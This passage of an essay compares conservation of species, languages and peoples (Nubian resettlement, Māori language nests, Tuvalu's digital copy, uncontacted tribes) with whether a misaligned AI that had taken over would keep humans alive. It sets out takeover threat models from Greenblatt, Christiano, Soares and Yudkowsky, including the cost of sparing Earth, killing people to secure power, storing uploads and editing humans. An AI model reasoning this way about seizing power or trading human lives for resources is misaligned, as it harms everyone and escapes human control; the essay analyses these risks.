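UNESCO's director of cultural activities, Jean Thomas, reportedly said that the organisation was interested in monuments and not in men (Carruthers, 2022, *Who is UNESCO really for?*). Officials had shown similar priorities 60 years earlier, when they limited the height of the first Aswan dam after the French public objected to the flooding of Philae (New Lines Magazine, *How Egypt's Aswan Dam Washed Away Nubian Heritage*). That dam still drove Nubians from their homes, and the authorities later raised it twice.

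A more charitable explanation is that UNESCO's job was culture, while Egypt and Sudan were responsible for their own citizens. The two governments may well have spent more on people than the campaign spent on temples. Egypt planned 16,000 houses for the first phase alone. Time's *Divvying Up the Nile* reported that Egypt also paid Sudan $43 million in compensation, after Sudan had asked for $100 million. That was about $800 for each person Sudan moved, and in total only slightly more than the cost of moving Abu Simbel. The UN's World Food Programme sent food to the settlers in Sudan.

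The donations also cost the donors less than their face value. A quarter of UNESCO's trust fund was Egyptian currency that the American government already owned, according to Aggregate. The United States had earned this money largely by selling Egypt surplus food, and could spend little of it elsewhere. Countries that helped with the excavations received a share of the finds, according to Memoria de Madrid. Even so, *Effort to save Egypt's Abu Simbel temples in 1960s remembered* reports that people argued at the time over whether the $36 million for Abu Simbel would have been better spent on something else.

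To a donor who loved ancient Egyptian architecture, a temple was worth nearly as much after it was moved uphill, so moving it had a *V* close to 1 in the rule near the start. But the Nubians lost a home that could not be moved as the temple was. Peaceful Societies quotes a man who left his village as a child and told the BBC 50 years later, "All my dreams are in our old Nubian one."

Outsiders recorded life in Egypt's Nubian villages before the move, in a survey funded by the Ford Foundation and described in the American University in Cairo's *Documenting Nubian Culture and Traditions*. One of the researchers, Fadwa El Guindi, studied the river beings in many local ceremonies. According to The Cairo Review's *Remembering Nubia*, she wondered whether people so attached to the Nile would struggle in villages without direct access to it. The survey could identify what the move would damage,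 but it could not give the new villages that access.

The Nubians repaired some of the damage themselves. In the new village of Abu Hor, they enlarged kitchens, plastered the house fronts with mud and built benches outside for neighbours to sit on. They pooled money for a communal guesthouse, and an old woman who had looked after a saint's shrine built a new one. But they had once celebrated eight saints' festivals in their own village and five more next door, and Abdelsadeq says they celebrated only one after the move.

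### What the Nubians won by objecting

Protests didn't stop the dam, but some Nubians changed what happened to them. In the Sudanese town of Wadi Halfa, people demonstrated against the move, and some refused to go, living in shelters built from railway sleepers until the government began rebuilding the town above the waterline in 1970. Officials in Egypt wanted to send the whole village of Tūmās wa ʿĀfya to Esna, where its people had already paid for land. When some families objected, the government held a vote, and 364 of the 1,363 families chose Kom Ombo, though they had to give up their claim to the land in Esna. Captive animals sometimes resist their keepers too, but they can't demand a vote on where they live.

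Nubians later campaigned to return to the shores of the lake. Egypt's 2014 constitution committed the state to organising their return within ten years, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *Young Nubians revive dream of returning to land in Egypt* (2018). But a presidential decree that year turned the land of 16 Nubian villages into a military zone. In 2021 the government opened a second round of compensation, according to Al-Monitor's *Egypt's Nubians get second chance at requesting compensation* (2021).

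The prime minister has ordered further payments to Nubians, but Egypt Window's *تعويضات النوبة تعيد الغضب إلى الواجهة وتترك حق العودة معلقًا* (2026) reports that activists dismiss them as painkillers that leave the right of return unsettled. The site opposes the government, so its account may be one-sided.

### Recording a language and keeping it spoken

Many Nubians born since the move do not use the Nubian language, according to people Al-Monitor cites. Linguists can record a language before its last speakers die. They film people telling stories and talking to each other, then transcribe and translate the recordings, and often write a dictionary and a grammar.

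The charity Arcadia founded the largest programme of this kind, the Endangered Languages Documentation Programme, in 2002 with a commitment of about £20 million, and has since given more. The programme has paid for more than 400 projects, with larger grants of up to about £150,000. Its archive, now in Berlin, holds recordings of several hundred languages, and anyone who registers can access most of the recordings for free.

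Keeping a language in daily use costs far more. Around 1913, about 90 percent of Māori schoolchildren in New Zealand could speak Māori. By 1975 fewer than 5 percent could, after decades of schools punishing children for speaking it. In 1982 Māori communities began opening *kōhanga reo* ("language nests"), preschools where older speakers talk to children only in Māori. By 1993 there were about 800 of them, with more than 14,000 children. Numbers then fell, and around 2013 the government was paying about NZ$90 million a year for some 9,000 children, or roughly NZ$10,000 each. One year of language nests cost more than twice as much as Arcadia's original commitment to hundreds of languages. But the extra cost of using Māori was much smaller, because the government would have subsidised preschool in English anyway.

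The results are mixed. In the 2023 census, 213,849 people said they could hold an everyday conversation in Māori, about 28,000 more than five years earlier. But the share of Māori people who could do so fell from 25 percent in 2001 to 21 percent in 2013. Elderly native speakers were dying, and many children moved from a language nest to a school that taught in English. The decline would probably have been much steeper without the language nests, although nobody can measure by how much.

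The money followed years of pressure. In 1972 campaigners brought Parliament a petition with more than 30,000 signatures asking for the Māori language to be taught in schools. In the 1980s others argued before a tribunal that the language was a treasure the government had promised to protect under its 1840 treaty with Māori chiefs. The tribunal agreed, and Māori became an official language in 1987.

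A recording can't answer a child or correct a learner's mistake, and it has no words for anything invented after it was made. It also leaves out most of what people say when no linguist is present. Still, it can be enough to revive a language if somebody wants to. The Myaamia language of the American Midwest had lost its last fluent speakers by the 1960s. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, learned it as an adult from documents left by missionaries and linguists, and spoke it with his children at home. The new speakers' Myaamia is bound to differ from their ancestors', since nobody alive can tell them exactly how it sounded. The regent honeyeaters that zoos taught to sing had an advantage because two wild males still knew the song.

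### Tuvalu's digital copy

Tuvalu is a Pacific country of about 11,000 people on nine low coral islands, nowhere more than five metres above the sea. NASA scientists expect daily tides to cover half of its main atoll by 2050. In November 2022, Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, announced that the country would build a digital copy of itself, starting with a small islet likely to be among the first to disappear.

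Surveyors have since made 3D laser scans of all 124 of the country's islands and islets. The government has also asked citizens for photographs, stories, songs and other things they want to keep, and it plans to move public records and services online so that it can keep working if its people are scattered. The digital copy holds places and documents, so it doesn't raise the question of whether a person would survive being uploaded.

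The copy has a legal purpose as well as a sentimental one. Under the traditional definition, a state needs territory and a population. Tuvalu earns much of its income by selling fishing rights in a stretch of ocean vastly larger than its land, and it could lose those rights if it ceased to be a state. In 2023 it amended its constitution to say that the state will continue permanently even if it loses its physical territory. The International Court of Justice gave this position some support in 2025, when it advised that a state does not necessarily cease to exist if it loses one of the elements that made it a state.

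Kofe presented the copy as a plan for the worst case and used the announcement to demand faster cuts in emissions. At the same conference, Tuvalu called for a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. It has also reclaimed land on its main atoll and built sea defences around the new land. So its government regards the copy as a backup. But Tuvalu is making the copy because it doesn't control what happens to its habitat, and it can't prevent the countries that produce most of the emissions from treating the copy as a substitute for the islands, as they could still do.

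Since 2024, a treaty with Australia has also allowed up to 280 Tuvaluans a year to settle there permanently. At that rate, moving everyone would take about 40 years, ignoring births and returns. Applications to the first ballot, in 2025, covered 8,750 people including family members, equal to about four-fifths of the population. Many of them may only want the right to leave. Australia also promised to recognise Tuvalu as a state however far the sea rises. In exchange, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other country.

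The treaty doesn't require Australia to stop exporting coal and gas. Although Tuvalu accepted places for migrants, its climate minister, Maina Talia, has continued to criticise Australia for approving new fossil fuel projects.

### Peoples left alone

North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, is about the size of Manhattan and home to perhaps 50 to 200 people. They attack most outsiders who land. In 1880 a British officer took six of them away. The two adults soon died, and he returned the four children. Indian officials used to bring the islanders coconuts, but stopped in the 1990s. Indian law now forbids anyone to approach within five nautical miles.

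Leaving the Sentinelese alone costs India little money. It has to patrol the waters, but it would keep ships and aircraft in the islands anyway. It also has to accept some limits on its authority. In 2018, the islanders killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to contact them. The police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there, but they did not try to prosecute the islanders and left his body on the island.

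By protecting North Sentinel, India mainly gives up other uses of the land. The island has dangerous reefs and no harbour, so this loss is probably small, as it is for many of the world's nature reserves. Great Nicobar, in the same chain of islands, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. The government plans to build a port, an airport and a new town there for about $9 billion, in the forest where a few hundred mostly uncontacted Shompen live. Officials say the project will not harm the Shompen, but Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) warns that it could wipe them out. The same government has protected one people and put another at risk, and the most obvious difference between the two cases is the value of the land.

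Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. It estimates how many face each of these threats, and many face several at once:

| Threat | Share of uncontacted groups |
|---|---|
| Logging | nearly 65% |
| Mining | more than 40% |
| Drug gangs | more than 30% |
| Agribusiness | more than 20% |
| Government infrastructure | at least 19% |
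| Missionaries | more than 16% |

The report covered in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) says that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, who works for an international group that protects isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse that forecast, but that the world was clearly at a tipping point. The danger from contact itself is well established. Survival International says that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

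Protection is harder in Brazil than on North Sentinel, because loggers, miners and ranchers can reach the land. The Javari Valley has more uncontacted groups than anywhere else in the country and is about as large as Austria. In 2022 gunmen killed Bruno Pereira near the valley. He had once headed the government's unit for isolated peoples and was helping local people patrol against illegal fishing. Further south, Brazil closed about 80 square kilometres of forest to outsiders to protect one man, the last survivor of a people whom settlers had probably massacred. He died in 2022, and ranchers soon claimed the land.

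Uncontacted peoples can't petition a parliament, but many mark their borders with crossed spears or traps, and some have relatives and neighbours who speak up for them. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in a forest with nickel under it. Survival International says that mining companies had known about them for at least a dozen years when it began a campaign with their relatives in 2023. One major partner has since withdrawn, and some potential buyers of the nickel have declared support for uncontacted peoples' rights. The mining continues, but the campaign has made it harder. Nothing in a seed vault or a frozen zoo could do the same on its own behalf. The campaign had some success because the companies needed partners and customers, and some of them cared about public opinion.

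## What it would cost an AI to keep humans

Unlike the mining companies on Halmahera, an AI that held nearly all power would not need partners or customers. Whether it kept humans, and in what form, would depend on how much it cared about them (*w* in the rule near the start), how fully each option satisfied that concern (*V*) and what each option cost (*c*).

### Human counterparts of reserves, zoos and freezers

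Besides sparing the Earth, sheltering people or running uploads, an AI could store brains or scans and never run them.

| What the AI keeps | Nearest conservation method | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Protecting habitat | The AI would probably stop people from building a rival AI |
| People in shelters | Captive breeding | Zoos keep a few hundred animals of a species at most, but shelters could hold everyone |
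| Uploads that run | None | An upload has no body, but may go on thinking and learning |
| Scans or records that never run | Seed banks and frozen zoos | A scan preserves one person's memories, while a frozen cell preserves only genes |

The Earth would be an unusual reserve because its inhabitants could threaten its owner. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies in a comment that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, guarding people would add little to the resources needed to spare them, but they would live more like animals in a fenced park than in the wild.

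Keeping humans as running uploads would fall somewhere between keeping them in a zoo and keeping them frozen. The literal human version of a frozen zoo would be a tank of embryos. An upload could hold a conversation or learn a song, which no frozen cell can do.

### Why the main cost is delay

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He estimates that sparing the Earth would then probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less, and keeping them alive in shelters would take an amount between the two.

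Food and sunlight would make up very little of what an AI would use to keep humans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive together uses roughly 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would take less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, and an even smaller share of the energy available from all stars.

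Time matters more, because the fastest way for an AI to expand its industry would probably wreck the Earth's climate and kill people as a by-product. To avoid this, it could do more of its early building in space, or pause while it moved people into shelters. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the comments on the post, he estimated that sparing the whole Earth would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

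A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. Light that leaves the Earth today can reach only the galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years, according to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Everything farther away is out of reach forever, and the boundary moves inwards past more galaxies all the time. Its radius currently shrinks by about one light year a year, measured against the galaxies. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about

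3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000, or one part in 5.5 billion.

This is close to the yearly loss of "one part in five billion" that Ord (2020) gives in *The precipice*. An AI's probes would travel more slowly than light and reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay would put about the same share of those galaxies out of reach.

The share is tiny, but the number of stars is not. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from the Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and that our own galaxy has around 200 billion. At Ord's rate, a delay would cost roughly this much:

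| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 2 billion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 33 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 400 billion |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 2 trillion |

Greenblatt's limit of a billionth for sparing the Earth therefore allows a delay of up to five years. A limit of a trillionth for uploads allows only two days to scan eight billion brains, unless the AI can scan them without interrupting its other work.

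Christiano asked how much an AI would gain by killing humans, and guessed between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He also guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. At Ord's rate, a one-month delay would reduce the AI's resources by one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. The agreement between his estimate and Greenblatt's is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on similar guesses about the delay.

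The AI would gain little by also killing everything else on Earth. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as the same area receives from sunlight in a day. Even if that energy brought the AI's expansion forward by ten days, the gain would be only about one part in 180 billion.

All these figures depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits may not hold if the model is wrong.

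### What different strengths of concern would buy

To apply the rule, we can measure *w* and the costs as shares of everything the AI will eventually have. The Earth then costs 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) and uploads cost 10⁻¹² (a trillionth). Greenblatt gives no separate figure for shelters, but a month's delay would make them cost about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

An option is better than letting humans die out if *w* × *V* is larger than its cost. This table gives the lowest *V* at which that happens.

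| Strength of concern (*w*) | Earth | Shelters | Uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | never worth it | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹³ | never worth it | never worth it | never worth it |

Sparing the Earth would take almost exactly a billionth more of the AI's resources than keeping humans as uploads. An AI with a *w* of 10⁻⁶ would therefore prefer to spare the Earth if doing so satisfied its concern for humans better by more than 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁶, or about 0.001, so almost any real preference for living people over uploads would be enough.

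With a *w* of 10⁻¹⁰, keeping the Earth would take ten times the resources the AI would give up even for a perfect result. The AI would keep uploads if they satisfied at least a hundredth of its concern for humans. But it would choose shelters instead if they satisfied more of that concern than uploads did, by a margin of more than about 0.16 of the whole, so a moderate attachment to living bodies would be enough to make it choose shelters. With a *w* of 10⁻¹³, the AI would still prefer that humans survived, but it would let them die.

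Suppose there were no shelters, and the AI thought that sparing the Earth met its concern in full and uploads met half of it. It would keep nothing if *w* were below 2 × 10⁻¹², choose uploads if *w* were between that and about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and spare the Earth at any higher value. The strongest concern in the band for uploads is about a thousand times the weakest. This band is much wider than the one from 9 to about 12.1 in the earlier invented example, because uploads would take so much less of the AI's resources than the Earth.

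Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which makes a billionth about $100,000. Protecting the only site where an endangered bird species lives typically costs nearly $1 million a year. Sparing the Earth would therefore take a smaller share of the AI's resources than protecting that one site takes of humanity's. But most threatened species get no project of their own, so a low cost does not guarantee protection.

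Yudkowsky illustrates this point with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. $77 is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's total output, yet Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford to. Under the rule, an AI with a *w* of zero will refuse any cost above zero. Greenblatt and Christiano agree with that, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about whether *w* is likely to be zero, which depends on how AIs come to care about things.

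### Whether the concern grows with the AI's wealth

A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that an AI that cared slightly about humans need not set aside a slight share of its resources for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if the AI got more of what it wanted by using each galaxy for something other than humans, it would use all of them that way.

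Suppose an AI would give up a galaxy the size of the Milky Way to keep humans, and values every further galaxy as highly as the first. That is extraordinarily generous by human standards, but the galaxy's 200 billion stars are only 10⁻¹⁰ of the 2 × 10²¹ within reach. The AI's *w* is therefore 10⁻¹⁰, and it would not spare the Earth. An AI that would give up only one star has a *w* of 5 × 10⁻²² and would not keep humans in any form.

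The result changes if extra resources matter less to the AI the more it has. For example, its satisfaction might grow with the logarithm of its resources, so every doubling adds the same amount. Losing a billionth of its resources would then reduce its satisfaction equally whether it had one galaxy or ten billion. In that case *w* would stay the same share however rich the AI became, and a slight concern would be enough to save humans.

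Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, even after learning how large that amount is. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader answered that this describes humans, whose motives compete, better than it describes an AI trained to maximise rewards. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged might have no reason to keep humans alive.

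An AI that "cares slightly about humans" might spare the Earth or keep nothing. Greenblatt's estimates of the resources needed to keep humans help predict the outcome only if the AI's concern grows roughly in line with its resources, or was enormous to begin with.

### How much cheaper uploads would be

Greenblatt also argued in the comments that once AIs were secure in power, keeping living people would cost between about one and a thousand times as much as making uploads. Another commenter thought even a thousand times was too low to be plausible. Living people need food and space generation after generation, whereas the AI could store scans without running them until it had a reason to.

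Greenblatt answered that upkeep hardly matters to a patient AI compared with the delay at the start. The AI would have to round people up whether it meant to house them or scan them. Even giving humans a whole star later would be a small loss by comparison. The commenter largely accepted this, then asked whether building from the Moon and Mercury instead of the Earth would cause a much longer delay.

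A zoo must feed a koala every day, so using a freezer instead saves a lot of money over a century. But if Greenblatt is right, nearly the whole cost of keeping humans would come at the beginning, so an AI would save almost nothing by switching to storage afterwards.

Another reader thought keeping humans alive would take far too many resources. Suppose each person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort, or about 8 tonnes. If an AI turned that matter into the best computer that physics might allow, the computer could do as much work in one second as all the computers that existed in 2025 could do in about three billion years. But 8 tonnes each for eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. This is the same as the peach objection, because it matters only to an AI that judges resource use by its absolute size.

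The ranking of the options by cost could also change if the AI kept fewer people. Greenblatt's figures cover everyone alive, but an AI that cared about humans as a species might keep only a few thousand. It could move them into a shelter long before it could scan eight billion brains, so a small captive population might cost less than a complete set of uploads. Sparing the Earth would cost about the same however many people lived there.

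A person who exists only as a stored scan is hard to classify as alive or dead. Greenblatt counts it as a death if the scan is never run, much as the Red List classified plants as extinct if they survived only as banked seeds. But he expects an AI with any motive to run the scans would do so, because running them would take so few resources.

One commenter described an AI that lets people choose between death, a bare life in a shelter and a life a thousand times richer as an upload. Most might choose to become uploads. Greenblatt would not count that as death if they were content with it on reflection, but the commenter doubted that the choice was real consent and thought most people today would consider it closer to death than to survival. If the commenter is right, the AI could fully satisfy its concern for humans even though nearly everyone it kept would, in their present view, have died.

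### Records kept for a possible buyer

The closest match to a seed bank is a record of humans that an AI keeps because somebody might want it later. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after such an AI. The AI stores records of people and sends probes across space. Eventually a probe meets aliens defended by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital humans for their own purposes, perhaps in a kind of zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending.

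This would not require the AI to care about humans at all. We can add a term to the rule for the payment the AI expects, *b*(*s*), so that it picks the option for which

*w* × *V*(*s*) + *b*(*s*) − *c*(*s*)

is largest. Suppose it sees a one in a million chance of meeting a buyer who would pay a millionth of its resources. The expected payment is 10⁻¹², just enough to cover the cost of scanning everyone, even if *w* is zero. And once the AI has a scan, it can sell any number of copies.

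Seed banks also store material for future users, but breeders already exist and want seeds, while the AI's buyers are hypothetical. Depositors keep ownership of their seeds in the Svalbard vault, but humans would have no such claim on their scans, and the buyers would decide what to do with them. Soares points out that aliens who bought a scan might wait billions of years before running a copy of the person, or alter the copy's mind first.

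A buyer could also insist on living people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humans build a safe superintelligence and spread through space, they should run simulations of worlds like ours. A misaligned AI that took over in a simulation and left its humans alone on Earth would receive ten real planets. A misaligned AI in the real world could not tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it might spare humans in the hope of receiving the planets.

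Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets if it left humans alone on Earth, less a deduction for anyone it killed while taking over. He would give only two for a smaller population living in freedom, or for uploads that ran and had experiences like those of physical people. These terms favor the equivalent of habitat protection over storage, much as a wildlife charity might pay more to protect a forest than to keep frozen samples. An AI with no preference of its own might then choose to leave humans on Earth, even though that would take more resources.

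In Matolcsi's example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible risks losing one planet in the real world to gain ten if it is in a simulation. That is a good trade if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven. But if sparing the Earth delayed its expansion by a month, the AI would lose about 33 billion stars in the real world, and ten planets would be far too few to make up for that. Soares also suggests that humanity's chance of building a safe superintelligence may be so small that almost nobody could ever give an AI those planets, and that those who could might prefer to use them for something else. Matolcsi answers that a small minority of a rich civilisation could provide the planets, and promises to contribute.

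### Impatience, rivalry and neglect

An AI might also fail to keep humans alive even if it cared enough to give up what Greenblatt estimates this would take. One reason is impatience. Suppose an AI values anything it gets a year from now 1 percent less than the same thing today. A month's delay would then lose it almost a thousandth of the value of everything it could get, and an AI with a *w* of 10⁻⁶ would accept a delay of only about 53 minutes to keep humans alive. Greenblatt adds that most impatient AIs would be less likely to take over and more willing to make deals with humans, since they would care less about the distant future.

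An AI competing with other AIs could lose even more by keeping humans. Suppose two equally powerful AIs have industries that double in size every month. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up half the size of the other. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets a third instead of half. It loses a sixth of the universe, which is more than 100 million times Greenblatt's upper estimate for sparing the Earth.

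Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but a single AI that delayed could lose the war. If they could all agree to pause for the same time, each would lose almost nothing. Soares expects one AI to win so quickly that a long contest over resources never happens. In that case, rivalry would matter less, and what happens to humans would depend on the winner's preferences.

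An AI could also never get round to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt says that people and organisations "basically never do a good job" of fulfilling priorities that are extremely small, take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. In conservation, for example, keepers did not save the California condor's louse, though they were already handling the birds and could have done so with very little effort.

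Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely for an AI, partly because an AI managing a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to handle small tasks. The absolute size of the stakes also counts in humans' favour. An AI with a *w* of 10⁻⁹ would value keeping humans as much as two trillion stars, far more than anyone valued the louse, so forgetting them would be a great loss by its own standards.

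### Greenblatt's odds of death and extinction

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and that there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. His estimates for the separate causes are:

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance that everyone dies |
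|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 10% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to alter them in ways as bad as death | about 4% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | about 25% of people die on average, including cases of extinction | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.

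Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends most directly on what the AIs would give up to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motivation to do so at 85 percent, and the chance that impatience, rivalry or error would stop them from acting on it at 20 percent. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival slightly, because the AIs might care much more or might not want to expand quickly.

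Whether an AI would care about humans at all matters more than the resources it would need to keep them. A reader who accepted the outline of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. On that estimate, there is at least an 85 percent chance that they would not care at all, and most takeovers would end in extinction however few resources it took to keep people alive.

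Greenblatt's own estimates have changed too. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he first gave a one in three chance that a takeover would kill everyone, then revised the comment to give perhaps a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of people. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that billions would die. None of these estimates comes from a testable model.

A weak preference gives people the least protection during the takeover. The AI is then risking everything it hopes to gain, so even a tiny improvement in its chances is worth more to it than the resources it would give up by sparing the Earth. With a *w* of 10⁻⁶, it would kill everyone if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than one in a million.

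However, mass killing might not improve an AI's chances of taking power, because it could provoke a stronger response and the AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill a much smaller share of the population than people might expect. Others reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots would not need one.

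## Whether conservation is the right comparison

The conservation record is weak evidence on whether an AI would care about humans at all because, although it covers thousands of species, humans made all the decisions. How people treat rhinos and frogs helps predict how an AI would treat humans only if the AI's concern for humans would resemble people's concern for animals, and would still do so once the AI had far more power than any government.

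### Christiano and Soares on caring a little

In a 2023 essay, Soares argued that AIs would not automatically come to value the welfare of all thinking beings. Christiano accepted this, but disputed that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them for their atoms.

Christiano argued that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want. They like having cows around, but they would also give up something so that actual cows could have what cows want. He thought humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures happened to exist. He didn't think humans would have to die if an AI devoted even a billionth of its resources to what they want.

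Christiano equates a millionth of humanity's resources with about $100 million a year, and the world spends roughly 240 times that on protected areas alone. This spending shows that people care about nature at well above the level of a millionth. It is much weaker evidence that they care about what animals themselves want, which is the kind of care Christiano's argument depends on. A reserve can maintain a population of deer without anyone considering what the deer want, and people raise and kill billions of farm animals a year in conditions the animals would surely avoid if they could.

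Christiano gave several reasons to expect some of this kindness in AIs. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have it. A tiny amount uses so few resources that evolution and training put little pressure on minds to lose it. A mind with many untidy motives is also more likely to have a kind one among them. Finally, developers train AIs to imitate people and reward them for treating people well.

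Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using one's own feelings to understand other people's. AIs lack that history, so he thought they would almost certainly lack the kindness. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that if ten unrelated things each made people a little kinder, kindness has many possible sources and AIs may have some of their own. He was impressed by one opposing argument, that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, which could remove its kindness. But he thought this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training.

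Soares replied that caring about weak creatures can mean many different things. An AI might grant every human wish, and only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. He also asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby would let it grow up. He doubted that people have even a millionth of the kindness Christiano described. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He expected that humans who met a young alien civilisation would also teach it friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires.

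Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI ends up with 100 separate motives, each with a 2 percent chance of being some form of concern for weaker creatures. The chance that it has at least one such concern is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only 1 in 100 forms of concern would leave people alive and well, the chance that it has at least one of those is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. Christiano and Soares could agree on the first figure and still disagree about whether humans would survive.

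Christiano thinks the safe forms of concern are common. When ordinary people find that a creature hates their help, they try something else. An AI would only have to notice that humans don't want to die, not work out what they would want if they were perfectly wise. Another participant added that someone who is unsure how to help others can leave them alone, much as India does with the Sentinelese.

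During the exchange, Soares came to think it a little more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them into something it preferred. He said the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. That outcome would still be bad, and his view remained far from Christiano's.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different doubt, that an AI might begin with something like human kindness and then reason its way out of it. People once made sacrifices to sky gods and plant spirits. Their descendants stopped because they no longer believed in such beings, and they didn't feel they had become cruel. A superintelligence might come to see "what existing humans want" as an equally confused idea. Christiano doubts that people would give up 99 percent of their kindness if they reflected for long enough, but nobody has been able to test this on people or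 on AIs.

### The case for an edited humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares think the conservation record counts against the hope that an AI would preserve humans as they are. People favour appealing species and would alter parasites that cause pain. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might choose to eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. An AI's wish to preserve humans would probably be just as mixed up with its other wishes.

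Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement. They think an AI with a few human values would more likely hold a distorted version of some of them than hold the full set at a low weight and spend a small budget on exactly what humans want. It might keep humanity to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer people's development towards its own odd tastes. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect something stranger, if the AI cares at all.

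The rule near the start shows what this argument depends on. Let *a* be the share of the AI's concern that depends on whether humans get what they want. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, depends on how much the AI likes the humans it has. Suppose unedited humans meet this second part of the concern to 0.9 and edited humans meet it completely, but that editing people against their will meets none of the first part. Then

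*V*(unedited) = *a* + 0.9 × (1 − *a*)

*V*(edited) = 1 − *a*

and the AI prefers unedited humans if *a* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If it found unedited humans only half as pleasing as edited ones, *a* would have to be above a third.

As long as editing people takes the AI almost no resources, it would make the same choice even if *w*, the strength of its concern for humans, were a million times larger. In the earlier calculations, a larger *w* could lead the AI to keep humans living on Earth instead of frozen, but it wouldn't stop an AI that wants to improve them from editing them. Only respect for their wishes can do that, and Christiano and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to have that respect.

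### What people have done to screwworms and mosquitoes

The first half of the editing argument fits the record well, since most conservation money for particular species goes to large, familiar or useful ones. The second half is harder to test. People have reshaped the animals they live with, for example by breeding pugs from wolves, but they have seldom deliberately altered a wild species, partly because until recently they had no practical way to do it.

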